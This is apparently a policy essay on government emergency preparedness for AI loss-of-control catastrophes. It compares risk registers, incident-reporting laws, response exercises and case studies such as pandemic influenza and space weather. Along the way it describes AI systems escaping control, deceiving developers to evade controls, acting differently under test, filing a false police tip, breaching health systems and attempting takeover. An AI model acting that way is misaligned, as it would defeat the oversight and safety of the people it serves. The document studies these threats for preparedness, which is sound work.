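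Researchers have begun to adapt the method to AI. The survey by Saeri and colleagues uses part of the same idea, because its participants spread 100 points across five levels of harm, including the unlikely extremes. The following example divides a loss of control over AI into steps, which the survey does not do, and uses invented numbers.

| Step | Chance of this step, given the one before | Overall chance in five years | UK deaths if events stop here |
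|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes its operators' control | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Nobody contains it within days | 30% | 6% | 20 |
| It disrupts essential services across the country | 30% | 1.8% | 2,000 |
| People never regain control, and nobody survives | 5% | 0.09% | 69 million |

The usual method would probably take the third row as the reasonable worst case and leave out the fourth. The third row scores 3 for likelihood and 5 for impact, while the fourth scores 1 and 5, so the fourth would look less serious on the matrix. But its expected toll over the five years is about 62,000 deaths, compared with about 35 for the first three outcomes combined.

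The example also shows the method's main weakness for AI. The result depends almost entirely on how often humanity fails to regain control of an AI system, and nobody can test that the way engineers in a nuclear power station can test a valve thousands of times to find out how often it sticks. If each of the four estimates could be three times too high or too low, the chance of extinction in five years could be anywhere from 0.001% to 7%. The low end is below the older UK minimum, and the high end scores 4.

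The list may also be missing some routes to catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that no model can estimate its own chance of being wrong. Dividing the problem into steps still separates the estimates that officials could improve from those they could not. Trials with current systems could better show how often an AI agent gets round its restrictions and how quickly its operators notice, even if the last row remained a guess.

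## How prevention, warning, response and recovery compare

An AI catastrophe should be easier to prevent than an earthquake, because it can happen only if people build and run the systems that cause it. Warning, response and recovery are harder for AI than for other hazards. Warning depends heavily on companies noticing what their own systems do and reporting it. Governments have little experience of containing an AI system that has spread, and in the worst outcomes nobody would survive to rebuild.

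| Hazard | Can people prevent the trigger? | How much warning is there? | Can people contain it? | Can society recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | No | Seconds, occasionally a minute | No, though crews can fight the fires that follow | Yes, over years and with outside help |
| Asteroid | Sometimes, by deflecting it | Decades for large ones that astronomers track; sometimes none for small ones | Not after impact | Yes after a small impact; doubtful after one several kilometres across |
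| Pandemic | Partly, through laboratory safety and checks on animal diseases | Days or weeks after the first cases | Sometimes, if officials act early | Yes, after every one so far |
| Nuclear accident | Mostly, through design and licensing | Minutes to days, depending on the fault and the operator's honesty | Usually, within a region | Yes, though some land stays closed for decades |
| AI catastrophe | Yes in principle, if every capable developer holds back | Perhaps years of general signs, but possibly none before the event itself | Probably while few copies exist; uncertain after that | Anything from full recovery to none |

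These answers are rough because every hazard in the table can be small or large. The AI row is the least certain because it covers events that have never happened.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), match a layer of defence to each of three steps in an extinction risk: it starts to cause damage, reaches a global scale, and reaches everyone. Prevention keeps the catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does.

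Extinction happens only if all three layers fail, so its chance is a product:

Chance of extinction = chance that prevention fails × chance that response then fails × chance that resilience then fails

Suppose those chances are 10%, 20% and 5%. The chance of extinction is then 0.1%, and halving any one of the three halves it. A government that can do little about prevention can still reduce the risk by the same proportion through another layer. But if nobody could survive a catastrophe once it became global, the last figure would be 100%, the chance of extinction would rise to 2%, and only action before that point could reduce it.

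Recovery is not one of the layers because it begins only after resilience has succeeded, and it could not follow extinction. Disaster agencies still have a role in the resilience layer, which includes food stores, backup communications and local governments that can work on their own. Officials have to arrange these before the event. A catastrophe that spreads from one country to others would also look at first like an ordinary national emergency, and the usual responders could still limit it at that stage.

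AI makes the last two layers harder to separate. An AI system that had already defeated attempts to contain it might disrupt the communications and supply networks that survivors relied on, whereas an asteroid doesn't interfere with survivors' food stores. An estimate of resilience based on volcanic winters would therefore be too optimistic for this kind of AI catastrophe.

The model also measures only extinction. If everyone survived but people permanently lost control over their future, the resilience layer would have succeeded, although the result would still be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, address this by distinguishing loss of control that people could contain at great cost from loss of control they could not contain. Recovery plans make sense for the first kind, but only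 prevention and early response matter for the second, even if billions of people remain alive.

### Prevention in a competitive industry

In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. This was good evidence that people could deflect a dangerous asteroid if they found it years ahead. No comparable method exists for earthquakes, so governments rely on building codes to limit the damage.

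AI is more preventable than any natural hazard in the table, in the sense that someone has to decide to train an advanced system, and a government that wanted to stop a dangerous model from being built would know whom to approach. Only a few well-known firms can build the most capable models, and they need large data centres and specialised chips to do so.

Competition makes restraint harder. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* argues that organisations feel compelled to deploy risky AI when others do, and that countries may put speed before safety if they fear losing a strategic advantage. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose safety team asks for a pause. Its leaders refuse because they think a less careful competitor would build the same system anyway. Companies could carry on for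 this reason even if each would prefer that everyone slow down.

The story is hypothetical, and companies do sometimes delay products. But it shows the weakness in the argument that prevention is easy because only a few known firms are involved. If four of the five leading developers hold back, this may achieve little if the fifth continues, and the number of firms that would need to hold back grows as others catch up.

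States can make restraint compulsory, as they do with nuclear power. Operators need a licence to build and run a reactor, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants. Wasil and colleagues recommend similar inspectors inside AI companies, with access to security information and regular meetings with staff. An inspector who works in the building can learn about a problem before the company has written a report on it.

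The rules for chemical plants connect prevention to local emergency planning more closely. European countries adopted common rules after a factory released dioxin near the Italian town of Seveso in 1976. Under the British version, operators of the most dangerous sites must send regulators a safety report, and the local authority must write an emergency plan to protect people outside the site. Both must test their plans at least every three years. Regulators must prohibit a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

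This arrangement partly answers the argument that prevention should be left to specialists. At a chemical plant, specialists judge whether the equipment is safe, while the council works out which streets to evacuate. A similar arrangement for AI could leave model testing to the AI Security Institute but require developers to tell emergency planners which services a failure might interrupt.

Other parts of these regimes would transfer badly to AI. A reactor stays in one place and inspectors can count its fuel, whereas a model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which people can copy like any other file. Wasil and colleagues stress that a government cannot recall weights once a developer releases them or someone steals them. A licence to train a powerful model would therefore have to require strict security, because revoking the licence later would not remove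 existing copies.

Nuclear and chemical rules also improved after disasters. Britain tightened its controls after an explosion killed 28 people at a chemical works in Flixborough in 1974, and governments agreed new nuclear conventions within months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Learning from accidents works when society still functions afterwards, so it is a poor plan for a hazard whose first very large accident could leave no functioning society.

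### Warning signs and who notices them

Earthquake warning systems detect the first, weaker waves and alert people farther away before the strong shaking reaches them. Officials have more time to act in an epidemic, but it helps only if they use it. Wuhan's health commission disclosed a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency 30 days later.

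Chernobyl is a closer parallel for AI, because the people who knew about the accident did not want to announce it. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government made no public statement until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. A convention adopted that year requires countries to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could release radiation across a border.

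Sweden could detect the Chernobyl accident without Soviet help because radiation is easy to measure. Outsiders have no similar instrument for AI. When an AI agent fills in a form or logs in to a server, the server's owner may be unable to tell it from a person or an ordinary program. The developer's records will often be the best evidence, and sometimes the only evidence.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. It proposes seven indicators to watch for, including scheming, manipulation and deception, so that technical staff and executives can agree on a response before the danger becomes acute. The institute's *Q&A* with the researchers suggests that control could fail gradually and then suddenly, and rejects the image of a sudden takeover with "blinking red lights".

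Agreed indicators would be useful, but some of these describe a system that hides what it is doing, so the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence of safety. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study commissioned by the UK Government, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) point out that models may behave differently in tests than in use. They also found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. AI has no equivalent of England's severe flood warning, which means danger to life and which everyone involved knows how to act on.

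China's national emergency plan of February 2025 names AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The paper takes this as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That may be right, but the listing doesn't show how severe an AI emergency officials have in mind or what they would monitor.

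A gradual loss of human control would be the hardest to notice. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) explains that there might be no dramatic moment when people lose their agency. Each step could feel like a convenience, so a system triggered by incidents would have nothing to record.

### Incident reporting laws

Several governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents. Under California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. The law gives this disaster agency a formal role in AI safety but not the power to shut down a model.

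The California law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

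The law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This is far below the scale of a global catastrophe, so the law should cover events that could precede one.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets deadlines that vary with the harm.

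| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the code, from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms | Duty from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

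Companies and officials could still disagree about which incidents count. Stix and colleagues note that SB 53 and the EU code both refer to loss of control, but that policymakers lack a shared understanding of what it means in practice. A developer that finds unusual behaviour in a model may have to judge within days whether it has lost control of the model or only found a fault.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

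A low-stakes incident in July 2026 tested how well warning works. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported this kind of behaviour on several real websites and called the impact minimal. It suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

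None of the three laws would clearly have required a report. The tip injured nobody and did not disrupt essential services, New York's law had not taken effect, and Haiku might not have met California's computing threshold. This narrow scope is defensible for laws about catastrophes, because an emergency office that received every odd chatbot message would soon stop reading them.

Reporting deadlines in the California and New York laws start when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that discovers one after two months can meet a 72-hour deadline and still report it two months after it happened. Shorter deadlines would not fix this. To discover incidents sooner, developers would need to keep usable records and check them soon after an AI agent has acted on systems outside the company.

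A disaster would probably be noticed sooner than the Philadelphia event, which went unnoticed for two months. A hospital would know within minutes that its computers had stopped working, although it might not know that AI was the cause. The Philadelphia case is better evidence about early warning, meaning the chance to learn from a harmless event before a similar one does damage. Early warning failed in that case, even though the model was working for its own developer.

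Another disclosure also came late. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* (Woollacott, 2026) links to a report that OpenAI's agents had breached Australia's Medicare systems. The Australian prime minister complained that the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach. Narayan, the UK minister, said in October that a similar attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable".

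Near-miss reporting is meant for cases like the one in Philadelphia. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, which makes it easier for pilots to be candid. The UK Government promised on 12 October to examine how to identify and report near misses involving AI (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It has not yet decided who would have to report them or who would receive the reports.

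### Who would decide what to do

Health authorities stopped the 2003 SARS outbreak largely by finding and isolating patients, but only after it had killed almost 800 people. Isolation worked because patients were most infectious when they were visibly ill. Containing an AI system would similarly depend on finding it early and giving someone the authority to act before it spread.

Wasil and colleagues examined whether the US government could detect and respond to three hypothetical emergencies: loss of control during AI research, the theft of a powerful model, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons. They looked at how officials would learn of a threat, how the information would reach senior officials, and what those senior officials could do.

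They found gaps at each point. An order by President Joe Biden required developers to report the results of safety tests, but a company that noticed a dangerous ability during ordinary development might not have had to tell anyone. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. An official who heard about a problem might not know whom to call. A senior official might also dismiss the warning, because it is not obvious why a model that speeds up AI research would threaten national security.

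In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, the government would have to halt the system's development, secure its weights and assemble AI and security experts within 48 hours. The president and senior advisers would then decide what to do next. The timetable assumes that officials already have the legal power to halt a company's work and know which agency would use it. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend a dedicated AI preparedness office, a hotline with trained staff, written criteria for activating emergency plans, and regular drills. Their three scenarios are plausible stories, so they can reveal missing arrangements but not how often anyone would need them.

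RAND tested decision-making more directly by running a two-hour exercise four times, with participants playing the US president's senior security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In the first half, a massive cyberattack hit the country and nobody could establish who was behind it. About a week later in the story, investigators attributed the attack to uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computer networks.

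Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, and some of those responses were incompatible. For example, the president might have retaliated against China in the first week, and the US government might later have needed Chinese help to contain the real cause. Participants also noticed that officials would depend on private companies for AI expertise and information about the affected networks. They asked for faster analysis, secure backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a response plan made before the crisis.

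Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, which is unsurprising because the scenario described agents that had already spread widely. The exercise is better evidence of what decision-makers would need to know than of whether a response could work, because the same problem of attribution would arise in a smaller attack.

RAND researchers made the general argument for planning in *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning* (2025). According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, their outline focuses on the institutions and rules that must exist before a response can work.

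That paper also considers who should make the decision. For accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too quickly for people to supervise, it favours automatic circuit-breakers like those that pause trading on a stock exchange. Officials would set the thresholds in advance, so nobody would have to give permission on the day. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, the paper favours increasingly drastic steps that national leaders authorise one at a time.

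Automatic rules would save time, but stopping a hospital's computer systems by mistake could kill people. The distinction also assumes that someone can tell an accident from deliberate resistance, which the participants in RAND's exercise could not do for a week. A sensible rule might allow automatic pauses only where a service can run safely without AI for a few hours.

### The UK's powers and its October measures

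The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security and existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. These powers could apply to an emergency caused by AI, because a long loss of electricity or food supplies would clearly qualify whatever the cause.

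These powers suit the early stage of an AI emergency less well. Ministers would need to show that an emergency had begun or was about to begin, perhaps when the only evidence was a company's record of an AI system behaving strangely. UK regulations also could not compel a server company in another country to act. Ministers did not use the powers for Covid-19, and Parliament passed a separate law instead.

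According to the lawyer Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and that existing safeguards relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. The claim about powers is too broad for a crisis that is already doing visible damage, because the government could then use its general powers of 2004. It is much more persuasive for the days before the damage is visible, when containment would be easiest.

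In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government would legislate on AI where evidence showed serious gaps. By October the position had changed, and the Cabinet Office announced that the government would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control. Officials had also begun planning for incidents involving AI agents, which they think could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

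One measure in the announcement was already producing results. Two pilot projects had used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems, and the government plans to extend the projects. Fixing such weaknesses makes the systems less vulnerable to any attacker, including an AI system acting on its own.

The rest is mostly a promise to examine options. As of the announcement, ministers had no new power to stop a dangerous system and companies had no new duty to report one. Narayan urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but the request was not binding. A useful law would specify who can order a company or server operator to act, how quickly, and who reviews the order afterwards.

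### What power, food and communications can do

Most recovery depends on help from undamaged areas. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, Japan could draw on money, workers and factories from its undamaged regions. The area around Chernobyl is still largely closed, but the people who left it had somewhere to go. A global AI catastrophe could damage every country at once, so each would depend much more on its own preparations.

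General preparation would help most in a loss of control that people eventually reverse. Backup power keeps hospitals and water pumps running, and separate communications let ministers and engineers coordinate when the usual networks fail or nobody trusts them. Food supplies could also be disrupted, because shops and ports rely on digital systems for orders and payments. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that losing those systems could cause a supply-chain catastrophe. It reports that researchers have studied how to feed people after global disasters, but no state has acted on the results.

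Existing preparations cover a much shorter period than an AI emergency might last. In March 2025 the European Commission encouraged households to prepare to manage for 72 hours without outside help. In RAND's exercise, a week passed before anyone knew what was causing the attack.

Reserves could also make leaders more willing to contain an escaped system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* suggests that a resilient society might even deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. This is speculative because it assumes the system would weigh its chances much as a hostile state would. Reserves would lose most of their value if people never regained control.

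Officials would also have to decide when recovery could begin. After a flood, engineers can restore electricity as soon as the equipment is dry and safe. But the paper warns that lifting emergency measures after a loss of control could restart the incident if the threat has not been removed. Hospitals and shops might therefore need their reserves for longer than the physical repairs would take.

The value of preparation in a misuse catastrophe depends on the weapon. Backup power and manual controls would help after an AI-assisted cyberattack. An engineered pathogen would leave power stations undamaged but could keep their staff and food delivery workers at home, so plans for replacing absent workers would matter more than generators. Communications would help officials explain how people could protect themselves, but stopping the infection would require protective equipment, laboratory tests,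 vaccines or treatments.

General preparation would help very little against a gradual loss of control. There might be no blackout or shortage, and AI could be running the power grid and food supply more efficiently than people had. The harm would be that society had stopped making its own decisions, which stockpiles don't address. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* counts gradual loss of control among accidental cases, for which it recommends automatic circuit-breakers. These would also work poorly, because a slow change may never cross the threshold that triggers them.

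One part of emergency planning, practising work without computers, would still be useful. It helps hospitals and councils keep some of the skills and paper procedures they would need to stop using an AI system. A council that has dismissed everyone who could process benefit claims by hand may have to leave a system running even if it treats people badly.

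## Whether being listed changes what governments do

People who want an AI entry and people who oppose one both assume that it would change what officials do. Past cases only partly support that assumption. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk assessments for about 15 years, yet the country was badly unprepared for Covid-19. Severe space weather joined the list in the early 2010s, and Britain had a forecasting centre for it by 2014. But twelve years later, most of the sectors a solar storm could disrupt had no specific procedures for one.

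### Pandemic influenza before 2020

Pandemic influenza received almost all the attention that supporters of listing could want for a risk. UK officials ranked it as the most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 onwards, and it had a written scenario, a lead department, a national strategy and regular exercises. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, he was briefed on his first day that a flu pandemic had a 3% chance of occurring each year and could kill 750,000 people in the worst case.

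The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, in July 2024. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, found that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

The 2019 assessment contained an influenza scenario in which 820,000 people died and a scenario for other new diseases in which only 200 died. The second toll was so low because officials had modelled the scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 and assumed that contact tracing would stop the disease. By June 2023 Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK, over a thousand times that toll. Nobody had written a scenario for a new non-influenza virus that spread as widely as influenza, although the UK Covid-19 Inquiry considered such a virus foreseeable after SARS and the related disease MERS.

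The influenza scenario also narrowed what planners thought they had to do. It assumed that nothing would slow the disease, so the government's 2011 strategy aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. Planners therefore gave little attention to preventing infections through mass contact tracing, quarantine or border screening. The health department never updated the strategy, and the government largely abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

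Some of the assessments gave false reassurance. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked to see it, received no UK-wide plan, and was not satisfied that one had ever existed.

The case complicates the ownership argument. The health department owned the risk, but it could not order the Home Office to build health checks at the border or make the Treasury plan for the economic cost. The Treasury had no economic strategy for a pandemic. The Inquiry concluded that the lead-department model was "fundamentally unsuited" to whole-of-government emergencies and recommended abolishing it for them.

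Exercises did not solve the problem either. By June 2020 officials had not finished work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus, a pandemic exercise held more than three years earlier. They had paused much of the work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, but the programme was already running late. The ministerial committee that had set up the programme no longer existed in practice.

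Listing the risk led officials to draft emergency legislation and do some of the planned work on managing large numbers of deaths. These preparations suited the listed scenario, which was mainly about coping with mass illness.

### Warnings about the method

The political scientist David Blagden criticised the UK's approach in 2018, in *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment*. He questioned whether scores for likelihood and impact can support the decisions that ministers base on them, especially for threats that depend on what other states choose to do. An adversary, unlike a flood, can respond to British preparations. AI risks present the same difficulty, because their likelihood depends on the choices of developers, attackers and governments.

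In January 2021 officials asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the National Security Risk Assessment, which no outside body had done before. The academy reported to the government that September and published its lessons in 2023. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the academy recommended using several scenarios for each risk and studying how risks affect one another. It also advised that likelihood "should not be the main driver for prioritisation", because officials often cannot judge it with confidence. It recommended giving more weight to a risk's impact and to how well the country could prevent or handle it.

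Following this advice takes staff, and Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies secretariat until 2020, told the Inquiry that the secretariat did not have enough to write several pandemic scenarios. Deirdre Hine had already warned officials, in her 2010 review of the swine flu response, that people would mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. The Cabinet Office is now reviewing the method, but any changes will not take effect until 2027.

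The UK Government made other changes sooner. In its January 2025 response to the Inquiry, it kept lead departments but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role in risks with a catastrophic impact score. The Cabinet Office now writes plans for individual catastrophic risks, which set out who makes decisions and what would trigger a central response. A single ministerial committee, which includes the health secretary, oversees resilience.

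The government has since run Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in its history, and used the early findings in a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. It expects to publish the full report in winter 2026, although the Inquiry recommended that exercise reports appear within three months. In December 2025 it tested independent panels that will examine its plans for the most serious risks. These steps came after the pandemic had killed hundreds of thousands of people, so they are probably a response to it more than to the register.

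### Severe space weather

Eruptions on the sun can disrupt power grids, satellites and aircraft. According to RAL Space's *Recent Space Weather Activities* (2012), discussions about adding this risk to the national assessment began in May 2010, and a group of scientific advisers formed that November. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, dates the register entry to 2011. RAL Space dates it to the January 2012 edition, and the Inquiry's list of editions has none for 2011. Officials may have added the risk to the secret assessment in 2011 and published it in January 2012.

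The Met Office opened its Space Weather Operations Centre in 2014. Bingham, a Met Office scientist, states in *Space weather activities at the UK Met Office* that the centre was a response to space weather's entry in the register. Lisk (2015), in *Met Office Space Weather Operations Centre*, likewise describes the national assessment as the start of preparedness planning.

Other accounts give the entry less credit. Gibbs, in *Space weather in the UK*, lists it as one of several reasons for Britain's interest in space weather, along with growing dependence on technology and a Royal Academy of Engineering report. The Exeter Daily's *Met Office to open Space Weather Centre* describes the centre as the result of more than three years of work with the United States, made possible by £4.6 million from the government. National Grid, which runs the electricity transmission network, also wanted the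 forecasts. One of its analysts called round-the-clock forecasts essential in the UK Government's funding announcement. The company had required new transformers to withstand solar storms since 2003, well before the risk was on the register.

The entry therefore probably helped officials justify a centre that scientists and industry already wanted, but saying that it created the centre would overstate its role.

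The centre's budget has since grown from £3.7 million in 2024–25 to £6.7 million in 2025–26, and will average £11.2 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026). The UK has also committed about £300 million to Vigil, a European satellite that should improve forecasts after its planned launch in 2031.

Listed risks receive no extra money automatically. The clearest evidence that being listed can affect a budget comes from the 2025 Spending Review. The Cabinet Office asked departments, for the first time, which of their bids would help with risks in the national assessment, and advised the Treasury on which to prioritise. Space weather was a large part of the case for five packages of bids, and all five received funding.

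Planning for the consequences went much worse. The National Audit Office found that four public bodies shared the lead role and that officials were confused about who was responsible for what. Until 2025 the energy department coordinated the work with the equivalent of half a full-time post. In 2023 it asked other departments about plans for 14 sectors and received six replies, only one of which described specific planning for space weather. In August 2023 officials began looking for someone to take responsibility for possible damage to microelectronics, but nobody has agreed to do so.

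The energy department ran three discussion exercises in 2024. One showed that nobody had arranged to alert local emergency planners to a severe solar storm. Officials then put larger exercises on hold because too few departments had plans to test. A full simulation with local responders has never taken place.

The centre succeeded because one expert organisation could build it on a modest budget. The entry led to much less progress on work that required many departments, none of which considered it urgent. Solar storms in 2024 and 2025 tested the forecasting and coordination arrangements, and the government judged that they worked well in 2024. But the storms were too mild to test how officials would make decisions about preventing or responding to serious damage.

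### The US Act after its assessment

Congress tried to ensure that action would follow assessment by writing the next steps into law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires an assessment, which RAND delivered in 2024, as well as a strategy for catastrophic incidents and an exercise to test it. It is unclear whether the government has produced the strategy or held the exercise.

In March 2025, a White House executive order shifted more responsibility for preparedness to states and local governments. The order left the legal duties to plan in place, because it cannot repeal an Act of Congress, but those duties are of limited use if the officials who must carry them out have new instructions.

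The US case is the closest to an AI entry because its list included AI. It shows that a law can make a government study extreme AI risks, but it provides no good evidence that the study led to preparations for an AI emergency.

### Biological security since 2023

The UK published a new Biological Security Strategy in 2023, covering natural pandemics, accidents and weapons. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office reported that departments were on track to meet all their medium-term commitments by 2028. It cited around £1 billion for health protection measures to support the pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres. The UK Government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) report that the government has met all the short-term commitments.

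The government is assessing its own progress here, and publishing a promised strategy is easier than being ready for an outbreak. King's College London's *Britain's biological security strategy* warns that new capabilities will not be enough without partnerships between government, industry and other countries. Some of the related spending also has other purposes. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* mentions £2 billion for life sciences, much of which would presumably go to research and industry anyway.

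In the foreword to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) progress report, ministers wrote that they take biological risks very seriously because these "regularly top the National Risk Register". But influenza was also at the top before 2020. Since then, a pandemic has happened, senior figures at the centre of government have taken charge of the strategy, and ministers have promised to report to Parliament on it every year.

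### What separated the cases

The table compares the three British cases with the position of AI in late 2026.

| Condition | Pandemic influenza before 2020 | Severe space weather | Biological security since 2023 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Health department, without power over others | Split between four bodies; science department now coordinates | Senior minister and deputy national security adviser | Science department for the AI register; no clear lead for an emergency |
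| Money | Officials moved staff to other work | Growing budget for forecasting; total spending unknown | Nearly £3 billion in the two programmes above | Funding for research and testing; no known budget for emergency response |
| Exercises | Several, but many lessons unfinished | Three discussions; no full simulation | Largest pandemic exercise so far | No known national exercise |
| Outside scrutiny | Little | Scientific advisers; auditors in 2026 | Public inquiry; yearly reports to Parliament | Parliamentary questions, but ministers have not published the AI register |
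| Varied scenarios | One at pandemic scale | One main scenario, based on the largest recorded storm | All five routes by which diseases spread | Five published policy scenarios; none written for emergency response |

Building a specialist service seems to depend most on money and a body able to use it. Preparing the rest of government also takes someone with authority over several departments, and outsiders who check whether the work is finished. For influenza, having a risk owner and a programme of exercises was not enough. Varied scenarios might have helped more than either, because they could have shown planners that they had no way to trace a fast-spreading virus other than influenza.

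These conclusions rest on very few cases, which were not chosen at random. Listing a risk and acting on it can also have the same cause. For example, the scientists who persuaded officials to list space weather would probably have asked for a forecasting centre even if it had not been listed. A fair test would compare similar risks that governments did and did not list, but no such comparison is available. Several accounts also come from organisations describing their own success.

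A government evidently doesn't need to list a risk to build specialist expertise in it. The UK set up the AI Security Institute and funded research on controlling AI without listing AI as an acute risk in its risk register.

### What an AI entry would bring

An AI entry would immediately require a lead department and a written scenario, which expert panels would review. It would also give officials a stronger argument for funding if the Cabinet Office repeats its 2025 exercise of matching spending bids to listed risks. Auditors would have a clearer reason to examine AI risk, as the National Audit Office did with space weather as part of a series of reviews of risks in the national assessment.

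Listing AI in the UK's national risk assessment would not guarantee an exercise on it, because the assessment contains more than 60 risks and the Cabinet Office oversees only one large national exercise a year. Space weather is listed but is not on the forward programme of exercises, partly because its potential impact is lower than that of a pandemic or a national power failure. Ministers could also include AI in an exercise without listing it. Albiston Shadow, a large home defence exercise planned for 2027, will test the response to hybrid attacks on the UK, although its scenario is secret.

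The impact score could therefore matter as much as being listed. The Cabinet Office takes a larger role in risks scored as catastrophic and has individual plans for them. If officials wrote a mild scenario, with an AI system disrupting a few companies, AI would probably be treated like space weather, with a coordinating department that has to ask others for help. A scenario in which hospitals, payments and electricity failed across the country could qualify for the stronger arrangements.

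The taskforce leading the government's wider AI programme reports directly to the prime minister, an advantage that influenza planning lacked. It could use that authority, which a single department does not have, to press health, energy and transport officials to plan. But the science department, the likely owner of an AI entry, has had a difficult start with space weather, which it took over from the energy department. Auditors found no evidence that the main steering group met between December 2024 and November 2025, a period that included the handover. The science department has since increased the coordinating staff to two full-time posts. An AI emergency would involve at least as many departments as a space weather emergency, so an AI entry would need more than two coordinating staff, and a minister who could insist on replies from other departments.
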